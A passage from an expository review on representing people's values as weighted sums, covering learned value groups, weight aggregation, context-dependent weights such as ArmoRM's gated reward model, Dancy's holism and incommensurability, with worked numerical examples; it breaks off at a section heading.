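Taken literally, a weight of 0.99 on comfort means that Swiss train travellers hardly care about time or money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect instead that the comfort scores partly reflect which routes people chose. Their definition of comfort didn't settle 28% of the comparisons, because neither route was better on both changes and headway. The networks could use all four features of a route, including its price and travel time. In the unsettled comparisons, the program could therefore give the higher comfort score to whichever route people tended to choose, perhaps because it was cheaper or faster, without any loss of coherence.

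The label still means something. If comfort alone decided the totals, then even a comfort score that predicted every choice in that 28% would have to predict about 73% of the others to reach 80.7% overall. In those other cases the definition determined which route was more comfortable, so travellers did tend to choose fewer changes and more frequent trains. But the weight no longer shows how much they care about these things compared with money, because the comfort score may already include money. A reader could check by changing only the price of a route and seeing whether its comfort score changes, which would mean the label is misleading.

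The perfect coherence of 1.000 shows only that the networks learned the researchers' definitions in the cases those definitions covered. It does not rule out this problem, because nobody asked the travellers what they found comfortable.

Further experiments with a single group show how much the fit depends on how strictly the program has to respect the definitions:

| How the program learned | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
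|---|---|---|
| Value scores first, then weights | 75.0% | 1.00 for every value |
| Together, with growing penalties for incoherence | 80.7% | 1.00 for every value |
| Together, with a small fixed penalty | 89.5% | Time 0.64, cost 0.90, comfort 0.95 |
| From overall choices only | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower for every value |

Each loosening of the definitions improved the fit more than splitting the travellers into three groups did. In the third row, the "time" score picked the faster route in only 64% of comparisons. In the last row, the scores matched the named values no better than chance, yet this single model reproduced nearly all the choices of 388 people.

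Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. They may be right, but the last model could also have memorised many of the answers. The travellers all compared different pairs of trips, and networks of this size have roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers to fit 3,492 choices, so the 96.4% is weak evidence about how well an unnamed model would predict new choices.

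### Personal dimensions without names

Some methods give up named values to fit individuals. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Poddar and colleagues and by Park and colleagues that personalises language models with user embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider embeddings uninterpretable and avoid them, but acknowledge that their own approach needs more data from each new person.

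A low-rank reward model shows what goes wrong with the names. It scores an answer x for person j as

Rⱼ(x) = uⱼ₁f₁(x) + … + uⱼₖfₖ(x),

where everyone shares the functions f₁ to fₖ, and uⱼ₁ to uⱼₖ are the person's own numbers. "Low-rank" means that k is small compared with the number of people. This is the same formula as a weighted sum of value scores, except that the personal numbers may be negative. What differs is how the program learns the functions. It gets only overall choices, and nobody tells it that f₁ should measure safety or honesty.

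People's overall choices between answers can't determine what the functions stand for. Suppose Ana's reward is 2f₁ + f₂ and Ben's is f₁ + 2f₂. Now define g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₁ − f₂. Ana's reward is then 1.5g₁ + 0.5g₂ and Ben's is 1.5g₁ − 0.5g₂. In the first description, Ana and Ben both like f₁ and f₂ but weight them differently. In the second, they like g₁ equally, but Ana likes g₂ and Ben dislikes it. Each person's score for any given answer is the same under both descriptions, so no choice that Ana or Ben makes can show which is right.

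Collecting comparisons for each value separately would establish what each dimension measures, which is the main benefit of requiring coherence. Developers can instead inspect the answers that score highest on a dimension such as f₁ and name it themselves, but the name is a guess, and a second training run might mix the dimensions differently. A model with unnamed dimensions may be good enough for a system that only has to please individual users, but it doesn't let two people see what they disagree about.

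### Groups of agents that act over time

The 2026 follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extends the method to agents that take many actions in a row. The new version also learns a policy for each group. It starts with a fixed set of comparisons. As it tries out policies, it regularly has some of the agents compare new sequences of actions and updates the scores, weights and groups.

The researchers tested the method on the simulated firefighters and car from earlier in this line of work. They created 15 firefighter agents with five different sets of weights among them, and 28 car agents with fourteen. The baseline was Mu and colleagues' method, which learns value scores and policies for many sets of weights but doesn't form groups. The researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the set that fit it best. All the scores below come from comparisons that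 neither method was trained on.

| Task | Measure | New method | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 |
| | Coherence, professionalism | 0.967 | 0.863 |
| | Coherence, proximity | 0.951 | 0.920 |
| | Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Car | Representativeness | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| | Coherence, achievement | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| | Coherence, safety | 0.883 | 0.750 |
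| | Coherence, comfort | 0.748 | 0.649 |
| | Conciseness | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The new method's clearest advantage is in learning what the values mean, especially safety. It isn't much better at predicting the car agents' overall preferences, and its comfort score is still wrong in a quarter of comparisons. It found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six of car agents, far below the true fourteen.

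Conciseness is far lower than for the train travellers, with the two most similar groups disagreeing on only about one comparison in twenty. As mentioned earlier, two groups in this study sometimes had different weights but the same policy. They stayed separate because the program merges groups only if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that quite different weights rank the available actions almost identically in the firefighter task, and they leave open whether such groups should be merged. Merging them would shorten the list and lose nothing in this building, but the two groups might want different things in another building.

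The new method's group policies were often not optimal, but they came close. In the firefighter task, 47.1% of them were on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for the rival method. At the weights where they did worst, they fell short of the best possible total by 0.17 on average, compared with 1.24 for the rival method.

The extra questions during training were essential. The 2025 algorithm, which asks none, predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences. But when the researchers trained agents on the rewards it had learned, none of the agents' policies achieved a positive total on both values. A set of weights and scores can predict most of a group's stated preferences and still be useless for choosing actions, because training leads agents to sequences of actions that the original comparisons didn't cover.

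### Do people mean the same thing by each value?

Comparing groups by their weights assumes that the groups share a grounding. Neither study tests this assumption. The simulated agents had the same value scores by construction, and the researchers defined the train travellers' values for them.

*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes how people can rank a value the same way but interpret it differently. Two people may both rank security first, although one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. A merged value system would also rank security first, but its definition of security might suit neither of them. The paper recommends merging people's interpretations only when the differences are small.

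Questionnaires have the same problem. Psychologists call a scale measurement-invariant if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers wherever they live. If Schwartz's security items lack this property, a higher average in one country may reflect how people there understand the items rather than how much they value security. Centring each person's answers, as Schwartz does, can't correct for this.

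*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how judgements attached to the same label vary. Lera-Leri and colleagues used a survey of 34 European countries and divided each country's citizens by whether religion was important to them. They labelled the religious group's value "religiosity" and the other group's "permissiveness". Each group's average opinions then determined the judgements of divorce and of parenting by same-sex couples attached to its label, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour).

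| Country | Religiosity on divorce | Permissiveness on divorce | Permissiveness on same-sex parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Spain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Estonia | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.23 |
| Georgia | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.60 |

On these figures, divorce has a negative score on permissiveness in Georgia but a positive score on religiosity in Denmark. A system that gave permissiveness all the weight would favour same-sex parenting in Denmark (0.46) and oppose it in Georgia (−0.60), even though the weights were identical.

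The table shows that researchers can't assume a label stands for the same judgements everywhere. It is weaker evidence about what people mean by permissiveness, because someone who considers religion unimportant doesn't necessarily value permissiveness, and only 6% of the Georgian respondents were in that group. To find out whether Danes and Georgians define permissiveness differently, researchers would have to ask them which acts they consider permissive.

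Average coherence can hide differences between groups or countries, which researchers could reveal by reporting coherence separately for each one. If 90% of people agree perfectly about what counts as fair and 10% hold exactly the opposite view, a score that follows the majority has a coherence of 0.9, which looks like a near-consensus.

### Merging weights into one compromise

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A town can have only one energy policy, however many groups its residents form. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore merge people's value systems by looking for the compromise that is closest to all of them. For a single weight, with each person counting equally, their method chooses the c that minimises

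(|w₁ − c|ᵖ + … + |wₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where w₁, …, wₙ are the n people's weights on that value. The number p determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose that three people give a value weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

| p | Compromise | Total distance from the three people | Largest distance from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 (the mean) | 0.87 | 0.43 |
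| ∞ | 0.55 (the midpoint of the extremes) | 0.95 | 0.35 |

With p = 1, the compromise stays with the majority. The third person could raise their weight from 0.9 to 1 without changing it. With p = ∞, only the two most extreme people matter, and the same change would move the compromise from 0.55 to 0.6. Using p = ∞ protects the person who is furthest away, but it also rewards exaggeration. The mean lies in between, and everyone has some influence on it.

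Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. These names are too strong, because the formula measures distances between weights, not how well people fare under the resulting decisions.

The distances can also depend on the units of the value scores. In the earlier example, one driver would spend five extra minutes to save a litre of fuel, and the other would spend 20. With time in tens of minutes, their efficiency weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the mean of 1/2 makes a litre worth ten minutes. With time in minutes, their weights are 1/6 and 1/21, and the mean makes a litre worth about 8.3 minutes, so changing the units changes the compromise even though the drivers' preferences are the same. The median avoids this problem if there are only two values and an odd number of people, because a change of units never changes who is in the middle. But with more than two values,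 taking the median of each weight separately may give weights that don't add up to 1.

The choice of p can decide which value comes first. In the European survey, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of citizens who call religion important as a country's weight on religiosity, and let larger countries count for more. The compromise weight on religiosity was 0.444 for p = 1, 0.495 for p = 2, 0.521 for p = 3 and 0.580 for p = ∞. Permissiveness comes first up to p = 2, where this weight is below 0.5, and religiosity comes first from p = 3. At p = ∞ population no longer matters, so Georgia counts as much as Germany, and the compromise is exactly halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22.

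A compromise can also be uninformative. Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value rankings of 795 participants in the Dutch energy survey that Siebert and colleagues had analysed. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. With p = ∞, all five values tied at rank 3, which gives the town no guidance on which to prioritise.

Merging what the values meant to people, recorded as which values were relevant to which policy options for each participant, worked even worse. The most common link, between leadership and letting the municipality take charge, appeared for only 45.2% of participants. Since no link had a majority, the compromise for p = 1 was that no value was relevant to any option. For p = ∞, every value was half relevant to every option. The mean at least preserved differences in how common the links were.

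### Several compromises instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets a population settle on several compromises. Each person has a tolerance, which limits how far an agreement may be from their own position. The method links people who are within each other's tolerance. It repeatedly moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling it back towards where it started. Links break when two people's positions move too far apart and form when they come close enough. People who remain connected end up with the same weights and the same view of which values matter for which options.

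The researchers tried this on 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey. With the narrowest tolerance, the participants formed 45 groups, many containing a single person. Wider tolerances produced eight groups, then three, then one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups, which wanted quite different policies. For example, one group ranked becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first, and another ranked it last.

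The method measures a person's satisfaction by how close the agreement is to their own position, and by this measure several agreements did much better than one. This result is almost guaranteed, since people in smaller groups of similar people don't have to compromise as much. The researchers also derived participants' tolerances from the distances between people, without asking them, so the number of groups reflects the researchers' settings rather than what anyone was willing to accept.

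The satisfaction formula gives some people much more influence than others. It divides each change in a weight by 1 minus the person's original weight, because it assumes that people most resist changes to the values they care about most. Suppose there are only two values, and three people with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on the first all tolerate a single agreement. The formula puts the compromise at about 0.71, which is closer to the third person's weight than any of Lera-Leri and colleagues' three compromises are. A narrow tolerance would put the third person in a group alone, where they would keep their weights but have no influence on the other two.

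## What happens when priorities change with the situation?

One person can also have different priorities at different times. A driver may care mostly about speed on the way to work and mostly about saving fuel on a Sunday outing. A single set of weights then misdescribes the driver's priorities on at least one of the trips, and an average of the two sets may misdescribe them on both.

People use the word "priorities" for three things that can change with the situation:

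- The weights can change. On the way to work, the driver might accept fewer extra minutes to save a litre of fuel.
- The meaning of a value can change. Outside a school, safety mostly means driving slowly, while on a motorway it also means keeping up with the traffic.
- The list of relevant values can change. Comfort may matter on a long trip with an elderly passenger and stop mattering when the same passenger needs a hospital.

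A value can also seem to stop mattering even though the person hasn't changed. If every route is equally safe, safety adds the same amount to each route's total and can't affect the choice, whatever its weight. It makes sense to check the options' scores before concluding that someone's weights have shifted.

Choices alone often don't show whether a person has changed the weights on their objectives or what they mean by those objectives. Suppose the driver in the earlier examples, who would spend five extra minutes to save a litre of fuel, would spend only two on workdays. One analyst might keep the scores the same and give efficiency 2.5 times as much weight relative to sustainability. Another might keep the weights the same and say that a lost minute reduces efficiency 2.5 times as much on a workday. Both would predict the same choices. To find out which description is better, they would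 have to ask the driver about efficiency separately.

### Dancy's holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy makes the strongest philosophical case against fixed weights. He defends holism, the view that a fact can support something in one case, be irrelevant in another, and count against it in a third. He rejects atomism, the view that a consideration that is a reason in one case counts in the same direction in every case.

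Dancy's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* begin outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know that a drug has temporarily swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that something is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favour for someone who wants to protest against the law. Dancy then argues that his opponents must explain why moral reasons would work differently from other reasons.

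He also gives moral examples. Keeping a promise usually counts in favour of an act, but it may not if you have promised not to keep your next three promises. Wiping someone's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it if the person is a torturer at work.

*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a later entry in the same encyclopedia, sets out the vocabulary that holists use for such effects. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, and a receptive audience *enables* it to be one. An unduly sombre mood *intensifies* the reason, other circumstances may *attenuate* it, and the remark's offensiveness may *defeat* it altogether.

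Most of this translates easily into weights. Intensifiers raise a weight, attenuators lower it, and defeaters set it to zero. Reversals are harder because a value that counts against an option needs a negative weight, which most models in this field don't allow. Their designers would have to put the reversal into the grounding instead, for example by scoring the torturer's comfort as zero or below. Dancy's argument also goes further than Kagan's objection to the additive fallacy, since a factor that can change direction has no constant contribution to estimate.

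### Can rules capture the variation?

Dancy's opponents, the generalists, think that moral thought depends on principles. One of their replies is to add conditions to the principles. If a promise to do something immoral gives no reason to do it, perhaps the real reason is "I promised, and the act is not immoral". If a promise made under duress doesn't count either, another condition can exclude it. Dancy answers that these conditions are not part of the reason. The promise counts in favour of the act, and the absence of duress only allows it to count. This distinction matters in a theory of reasons, but much less to a programmer, who only needs to know when a promise should count.

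A second reply is that the variable reasons derive from a fixed core. The fact that my son expects me in London is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not, but on this view, when it is a reason, that is because of an unchanging duty to keep promises. Another version puts virtues such as honesty and generosity in the core. Dancy objects to this version with the example of wiping a torturer's brow, which is considerate but not made any better by being so.

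The reply most relevant to weights accepts holism, the view that reasons vary with context, but says that the variation may itself follow rules. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* gives Kant as an example. On one reading, he held that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the act is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise, so the reason varies with context according to a rule. Dancy objects that if holism is true, such rules would be "cosmic accidents". His critics reply that this depends on what goodness is. For instance, if being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, then the rule that pleasure is good unless it is malicious is no accident.

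Selim Berker also objects that particularists leave it unclear what they mean when they say that a consideration "counts in favour" of an act, because they have to say that no finite formula takes us from all the reasons in a case to a verdict.

I think holism rules out fixed weights but not a function that assigns weights to situations. To rule that out too, Dancy would need the stronger claim that no manageable function is good enough, which is more plausible in some domains than in others. Perhaps a dozen circumstances change what drivers want from a navigation app, so a few rules may cover nearly all of them. Dancy's worry applies more to a chatbot that people can ask about anything. He accepts that people learn from past cases, but only what sort of thing to look out for. On that view, a learned weight is a reasonable starting point for a new kind of case, but it may not reflect what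 matters there.

### Weights that change with the question

Holism is about changes in priorities that a person would defend. But people's answers also change when a researcher words the question differently, and nobody would defend changing their priorities for that reason. The classic evidence is in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), by the psychologists Tversky, Sattath and Slovic.

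In one of their problems, about 600 people die in traffic accidents in Israel each year. One programme would cut this to 500 deaths and cost $55 million a year, and another would cut it to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of respondents chose the programme that saves more lives. But when the researchers left out one number and asked respondents to fill it in so that the programmes were equally good, only about 4% of the answers implied a preference for that programme.

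Suppose someone says that the first programme would match the second if it cost $40 million. They would then pay an extra $28 million to save 70 lives, or $400,000 per life. Choosing the first programme at $55 million implies they would pay at least $43 million to save those lives, or about $614,000 each. If we scale cost and lives saved to each range from 0 to 1 across the two programmes, the matching answer implies a weight of 28/71, or about 0.39, on saving lives, while the choice implies a weight of at least 0.5.

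Tversky and colleagues explain this by contingent weighting, the idea that the weights depend on the task. When people choose, they give extra weight to the attribute that seems most important, here the number of deaths, which is called the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends this finding to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing or saying how strongly they preferred an option than when filling in a missing number or naming an equivalent amount of money. Rating scales gave intermediate results.

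The effect also appears among experts. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 1,348 people, some from a diverse Swedish sample and others international experts on health-care priorities. Participants first indicated which treatments they considered equally good, then chose between them. Those from the general population chose the treatment that was better for health but more expensive in 92% of cases, and the experts did so in 84%.

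Someone who is indifferent can break every tie in favour of health without contradicting themselves, so these percentages could reflect tie-breaking. The road-safety result is harder to explain this way, because nearly all the matching answers implied that the cheaper programme was better.

An apparent change in weights may instead be a change in how people combine the same scores. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to judge gambles and found results that contingent weighting couldn't explain. Under certain conditions, people's attractiveness ratings fitted the sum of a gamble's subjective probability and its utility, while the prices they gave fitted the product of the two, with the same underlying scales. An analyst who fitted a weighted sum to both sets of answers could wrongly report that people's weights had shifted.

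No question format is obviously neutral, which is a practical problem for developers. If half the data come from choices and half from matching questions, a program may learn two sets of weights and treat the difference as an effect of people's situations. Recording how each question was asked would at least let developers see when this happens.

### Values that fit a context

Researchers also disagree about whether the list of values should be the same in every context. Schwartz designed his values to be general. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) argue that we need context-specific values to understand people's decisions and build agents that align with them. In their method, Axies, human annotators read what people wrote about a topic and name the values they find, while a language-processing program helps decide what the annotators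 read next.

They tested it on two topics, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Six annotators produced the lists of values, and two policy experts and 72 crowd workers compared these with Schwartz's values. The new values were more specific to the topic and more suitable for labelling values in people's texts. The lists did not depend much on which annotators made them.

Using a different list of values for each context makes a person's priorities harder to compare across contexts. The Dutch energy survey described earlier used values such as "leadership" and "nature and landscape", which suit a municipality's energy policy but would be of little use for describing priorities in a pandemic. If leadership appears on only one of the lists, a reader can't tell whether someone cares more about it in one context than in another.

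Osman and d'Inverno keep the general concept and record its local meanings underneath. They represent a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that runs from an abstract label such as fairness, through more specific labels, to definitions that a computer can check. Every item can have an importance, and a general item's importance is an average of the importances below it. A community that finds a definition unsuitable keeps it in the taxonomy but sets its importance to zero.

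For the two communities that use the uHelp app, the definitions of fairness look like this:

| Definition of fairness | Single mothers | Volunteers for older people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests match offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Requests match the times a member was chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers share the tasks evenly | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The numbers measure importance on a scale from −1 to 1, so they don't add up to 1. In the example, the single mothers begin with only the idea of balanced give and take. They adopt the even sharing of tasks after seeing the other community's definition, and the taxonomy records the change. The first two definitions differ because some members may offer help but never get chosen. Under the second, the app would stop those members from asking for help.

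A taxonomy represents a change in a value's meaning as a change in the weights one level below it. This makes the change visible, but readers still have to check the definitions. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for the first definition divides requests by offers and treats a higher ratio as fairer, so it rewards members who ask for more help than they offer. The single mothers wanted the opposite, and readers could not discover this mismatch from the importances in the table. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) points to a broader form of this problem. Guidelines for AI often describe values in vague language, which leaves developers to interpret them for each application.

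*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes another format, the moral graph, which has no numerical weights. Each link in the graph records broad agreement that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. An algorithm such as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, can then work out which values should guide a system in a given context. The graph doesn't show how much of one value people would trade for another.

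### A function from contexts to weights

If we keep the values and their meanings fixed, we can let the weights alone depend on the context. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, write the total for option e in context c as

A(c, e) = w₁(c)s₁(e) + … + wₘ(c)sₘ(e).

A context consists of features such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. In every context, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The scores don't depend on the context or the person, so a reader can compare one person's weights across contexts, or two people's weights in the same context.

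In the two-route example, the driver switched from the highway to the city route when the weight on efficiency passed 0.73. A contextual model could set that weight to 0.8 for business trips and 0.5 for leisure trips. It would then predict the city route for business and the highway for leisure, which no single set of weights can do.

The proposed system would learn from two kinds of comparison. Domain experts would say which of two options does better on each value, and their answers would determine the scores. Each person would then say which option they prefer overall in a given context, and the system would look for a function that turns the features of the context into weights that fit those preferences. Fitting the experts' answers takes priority, so that a person's overall preferences don't distort what the values mean.

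The formula allows the weights to change constantly. If the time of day is one of the features, the function may produce different weights at 9:00 and at 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this unreasonable for a person. They suggest limiting the number of contexts with their own weights, by clustering similar contexts or by learning explicit rules. A reader could check a rule such as "on business trips, efficiency gets 0.8" without knowing how the program found it.

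The paper proposes an architecture but reports no experiment, leaving tests on real route choices to future work. The scale of the scores could distort the results of such tests. In the earlier example, adding a slow route raised the driver's normalised weight on efficiency from 0.43 to 0.75, although the driver's preferences stayed the same. If city and country trips offer different ranges of travel times, and the program normalises the scores separately for each context, the weights will differ between them even for a driver whose priorities never change.

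### ArmoRM

Wang, Xiong and colleagues had already built a system of this kind for training language models. Their reward model, ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and their weights depend on the user's prompt. They argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count more when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer than when someone wants help with a maths problem.

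ArmoRM scores an answer in four steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3 8B, reads the prompt and the answer and turns them into a long list of numbers.
2. A linear layer converts these numbers into 19 scores. The researchers trained it on eight datasets in which answers had separate ratings for different qualities.
3. A gating network, which sees only the prompt, produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained it on ten datasets of choices between two answers.
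4. The program multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results.

Most of the 19 scores tend to be higher for wordier answers, so before the last step the program also subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.

This makes the weights harder to read. Suppose the gating network gives helpfulness 0.6 and correctness 0.4, and the corrections subtract 0.5 times the verbosity score from helpfulness and 0.25 times the verbosity score from correctness. The total is then

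0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × correctness − 0.4 × verbosity.

The penalty on verbosity is as large as the weight on correctness, but it doesn't appear among the gating network's weights, which are never negative.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The ordinary reward model from which ArmoRM took its language model scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's gain over the ordinary model came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1). ArmoRM did slightly worse on easier chat questions (96.9 against 99.4).

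It is unclear how much of this gain comes from letting the weights vary, because the published comparison has no version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights. The maths example is also weaker than it looks, because if all the answers to a maths problem are equally safe, a fixed weight on safety does harm only by adding errors in the safety score to the total. A later section discusses whether the gating weights explain the model's decisions.

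Researchers have since reused ArmoRM's scores, sometimes without its gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a small language model on mixtures of a few of the 19 objectives and tests it on others it did not see in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, compares ArmoRM with Skywork, a model that produces a single score. Skywork's preference between two answers forms about 90% of the way through its layers. ArmoRM's forms earlier on average, and the depth varies much more between pairs of answers. The paper attributes these differences to the gated design, although the two models also differ in other ways.

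*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct successor, a concept bottleneck reward model with ten named concepts. Its weights again depend only on the prompt, but they can be negative. Laguna and colleagues list several problems with ArmoRM: some of its objectives are redundant, the ratings for different objectives come from different datasets, and nobody had tested whether each score measures the quality it is named after. Their model learns every concept from the same pairs of answers, and they report how often it picks the better answer on each concept. However, the labels come from GPT-4o, so the model learns GPT-4o's standards for honesty or helpfulness, which may differ from users' standards.

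### What contexts cost the reader

Describing a person's weights on five values takes four free numbers, because the weights add up to 1. If the person has a separate set of weights in each of twelve contexts, the description takes 48. In general, m values and k contexts require k(m − 1) numbers.

Fitting separate weights for each context also leaves less data for estimating each set. If the 60 answers per session in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study were divided evenly among twelve contexts, there would be only five for each set of weights.

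Rules can shorten the list. Suppose the twelve contexts come from three trip purposes, two kinds of weather, and day or night. A designer could give one set of weights for an ordinary case, such as a commute on a dry day, and add rules for how the weights change in other cases. "At night, multiply the weight on safety by 1.5" is one rule, and three more could cover rain and the other two purposes. After applying the rules, the program rescales the weights to add up to 1.

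| Description, with five values | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| One set of weights | 4 |
| One set plus four rules, each changing one weight | 8 |
| A separate set for each of twelve contexts | 48 |
| Twelve contexts for each of three groups of people | 144 |

Eight numbers are much easier to read than 48, but they require the extra assumption that night changes the weight on safety by the same proportion whatever the weather and the purpose of the trip. Dancy doubts this kind of regularity. A designer can test the assumption by collecting choices made at night in the rain and checking whether the rules for night and rain together predict them.

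ArmoRM is far beyond the last row of the table. It gives each prompt its own 18 free numbers, using a network with about 6.3 million adjustable parameters. A reader can inspect the weights for one prompt, but has no list of contexts to read and no short description of how the weights will change for the next prompt.

### When weights can explain anything

Suppose we go one step further and let the weights depend on the options themselves. Take any two options e and f where e is better on one value by an amount a, and f is better on another by an amount b. Put weight w on the first value, 1 − w on the second and nothing on the rest. Then e wins whenever wa > (1 − w)b, that is, whenever

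w > b/(a + b).

Since b/(a + b) is always between 0 and 1, some weight makes e win and some smaller weight makes f win. We can therefore find weights that fit whichever one the person chose.

This works even for choices that go round in a circle. Let three routes score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) on safety and comfort, and call them A, B and C. Someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A:

| Choice | Weight on safety | Total for the chosen route | Total for the other route |
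|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| C over A | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Each row looks like a sensible explanation, and other weights would fit the opposite circle just as well. There are eight ways to answer these three questions. Apart from ties, fixed weights can produce only two of them, A over B over C or the reverse. Weights that depend on the comparison can produce all eight, so we learn nothing about the person from finding that such weights fit.

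Such weights still rule out only choices where the chosen option is worse on some value and better on none. These choices get rarer as the list of values grows. If the values vary independently, one option beats the other on every value in only one pair in 16 when there are five values, and in one pair in 262,144 when there are 19.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use a formulation with this much freedom. Given a prompt and two answers, they assume an ideal list of qualities and an ideal weight for each, and both the qualities and the weights may depend on the prompt and on both answers. They say we can infer which qualities were used in a judgement only after seeing the comparison. The formulation doesn't even rule out preferring an answer that is worse on every quality we first thought of, because we can always add another quality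 on which it does better.

Weights set in advance suit tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but in open-ended conversation or role-play it is hard to know beforehand what will matter. This is a reason to use generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before giving a verdict. The critique describes the qualities that decided the verdict.

On its own, the formulation can fit any choice between two answers that each have some merit. It becomes testable only when something other than the verdict constrains the weights. This matters because a model can give a correct verdict with a flawed critique. When Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with ones people had written, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. In one example about the French Revolution, a model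 picks the right answer because of the answer's structure and calls both answers factually correct, but the human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

Their remedy is to reward a model for matching the main points of the human critiques as well as for reaching the right verdict, which improved both the critiques and the verdicts. The constraint is imperfect because the program that judges whether two critiques match agreed with the researchers' labels in about 86% of 49 test cases. Still, comparing a model's critique with what a person wrote can show that it is wrong, a check that freely chosen weights don't allow.

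Weights can also depend on the options and still yield testable predictions if a fixed rule sets them. One such rule gives twice the weight to whichever value differs most between the two options. This rule may predict circular choices, but it specifies which ones, so an observer can check whether people make them.

Conversely, weights that depend only on the context can be nearly uninformative in practice. If a dataset contains only one pair of answers per prompt, the prompt identifies the pair, and a flexible enough gating network can find weights that fit almost every recorded choice. Only its predictions for new prompts, such as those in RewardBench, show whether it has learned anything general. A navigation app that treated 9:00 and 9:01 as separate contexts would have the same problem, because hardly any driver makes enough choices in the same minute to prove the weights wrong.

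## What if people refuse to trade one value against another?

A model whose weights change with the situation still assumes that, in each situation, a person would trade some amount of one value for another. People often deny this, saying that safety and beauty have no common measure, that they can't choose between two careers, or that no benefit could justify felling an old forest. Philosophers have called all of these incommensurability. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) says the term covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

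### Three claims under one name

Some people who refuse to trade one value against another mean that the two have no common unit. That is not an objection to weights as long as the person can rank the options, because the theorems about additive preferences construct a common scale from the ranking. For example, a driver can decide that saving a litre of fuel is worth five minutes, even though litres and minutes have no common unit.

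Others mean that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good. This violates completeness, one of the conditions for a weighted sum. No single list of weights can represent this, because two totals are either equal or one is larger than the other.

People who refuse a trade can also mean that making it would be wrong. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz thinks that believing companionship and money are incommensurable is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, or that people who would take the money are acting against reason, but he thinks they have chosen a kind of life that leaves companionship out. This kind of refusal differs from being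 unable to rank two options, because someone who angrily rejects the offer isn't undecided.

### The small-improvement argument

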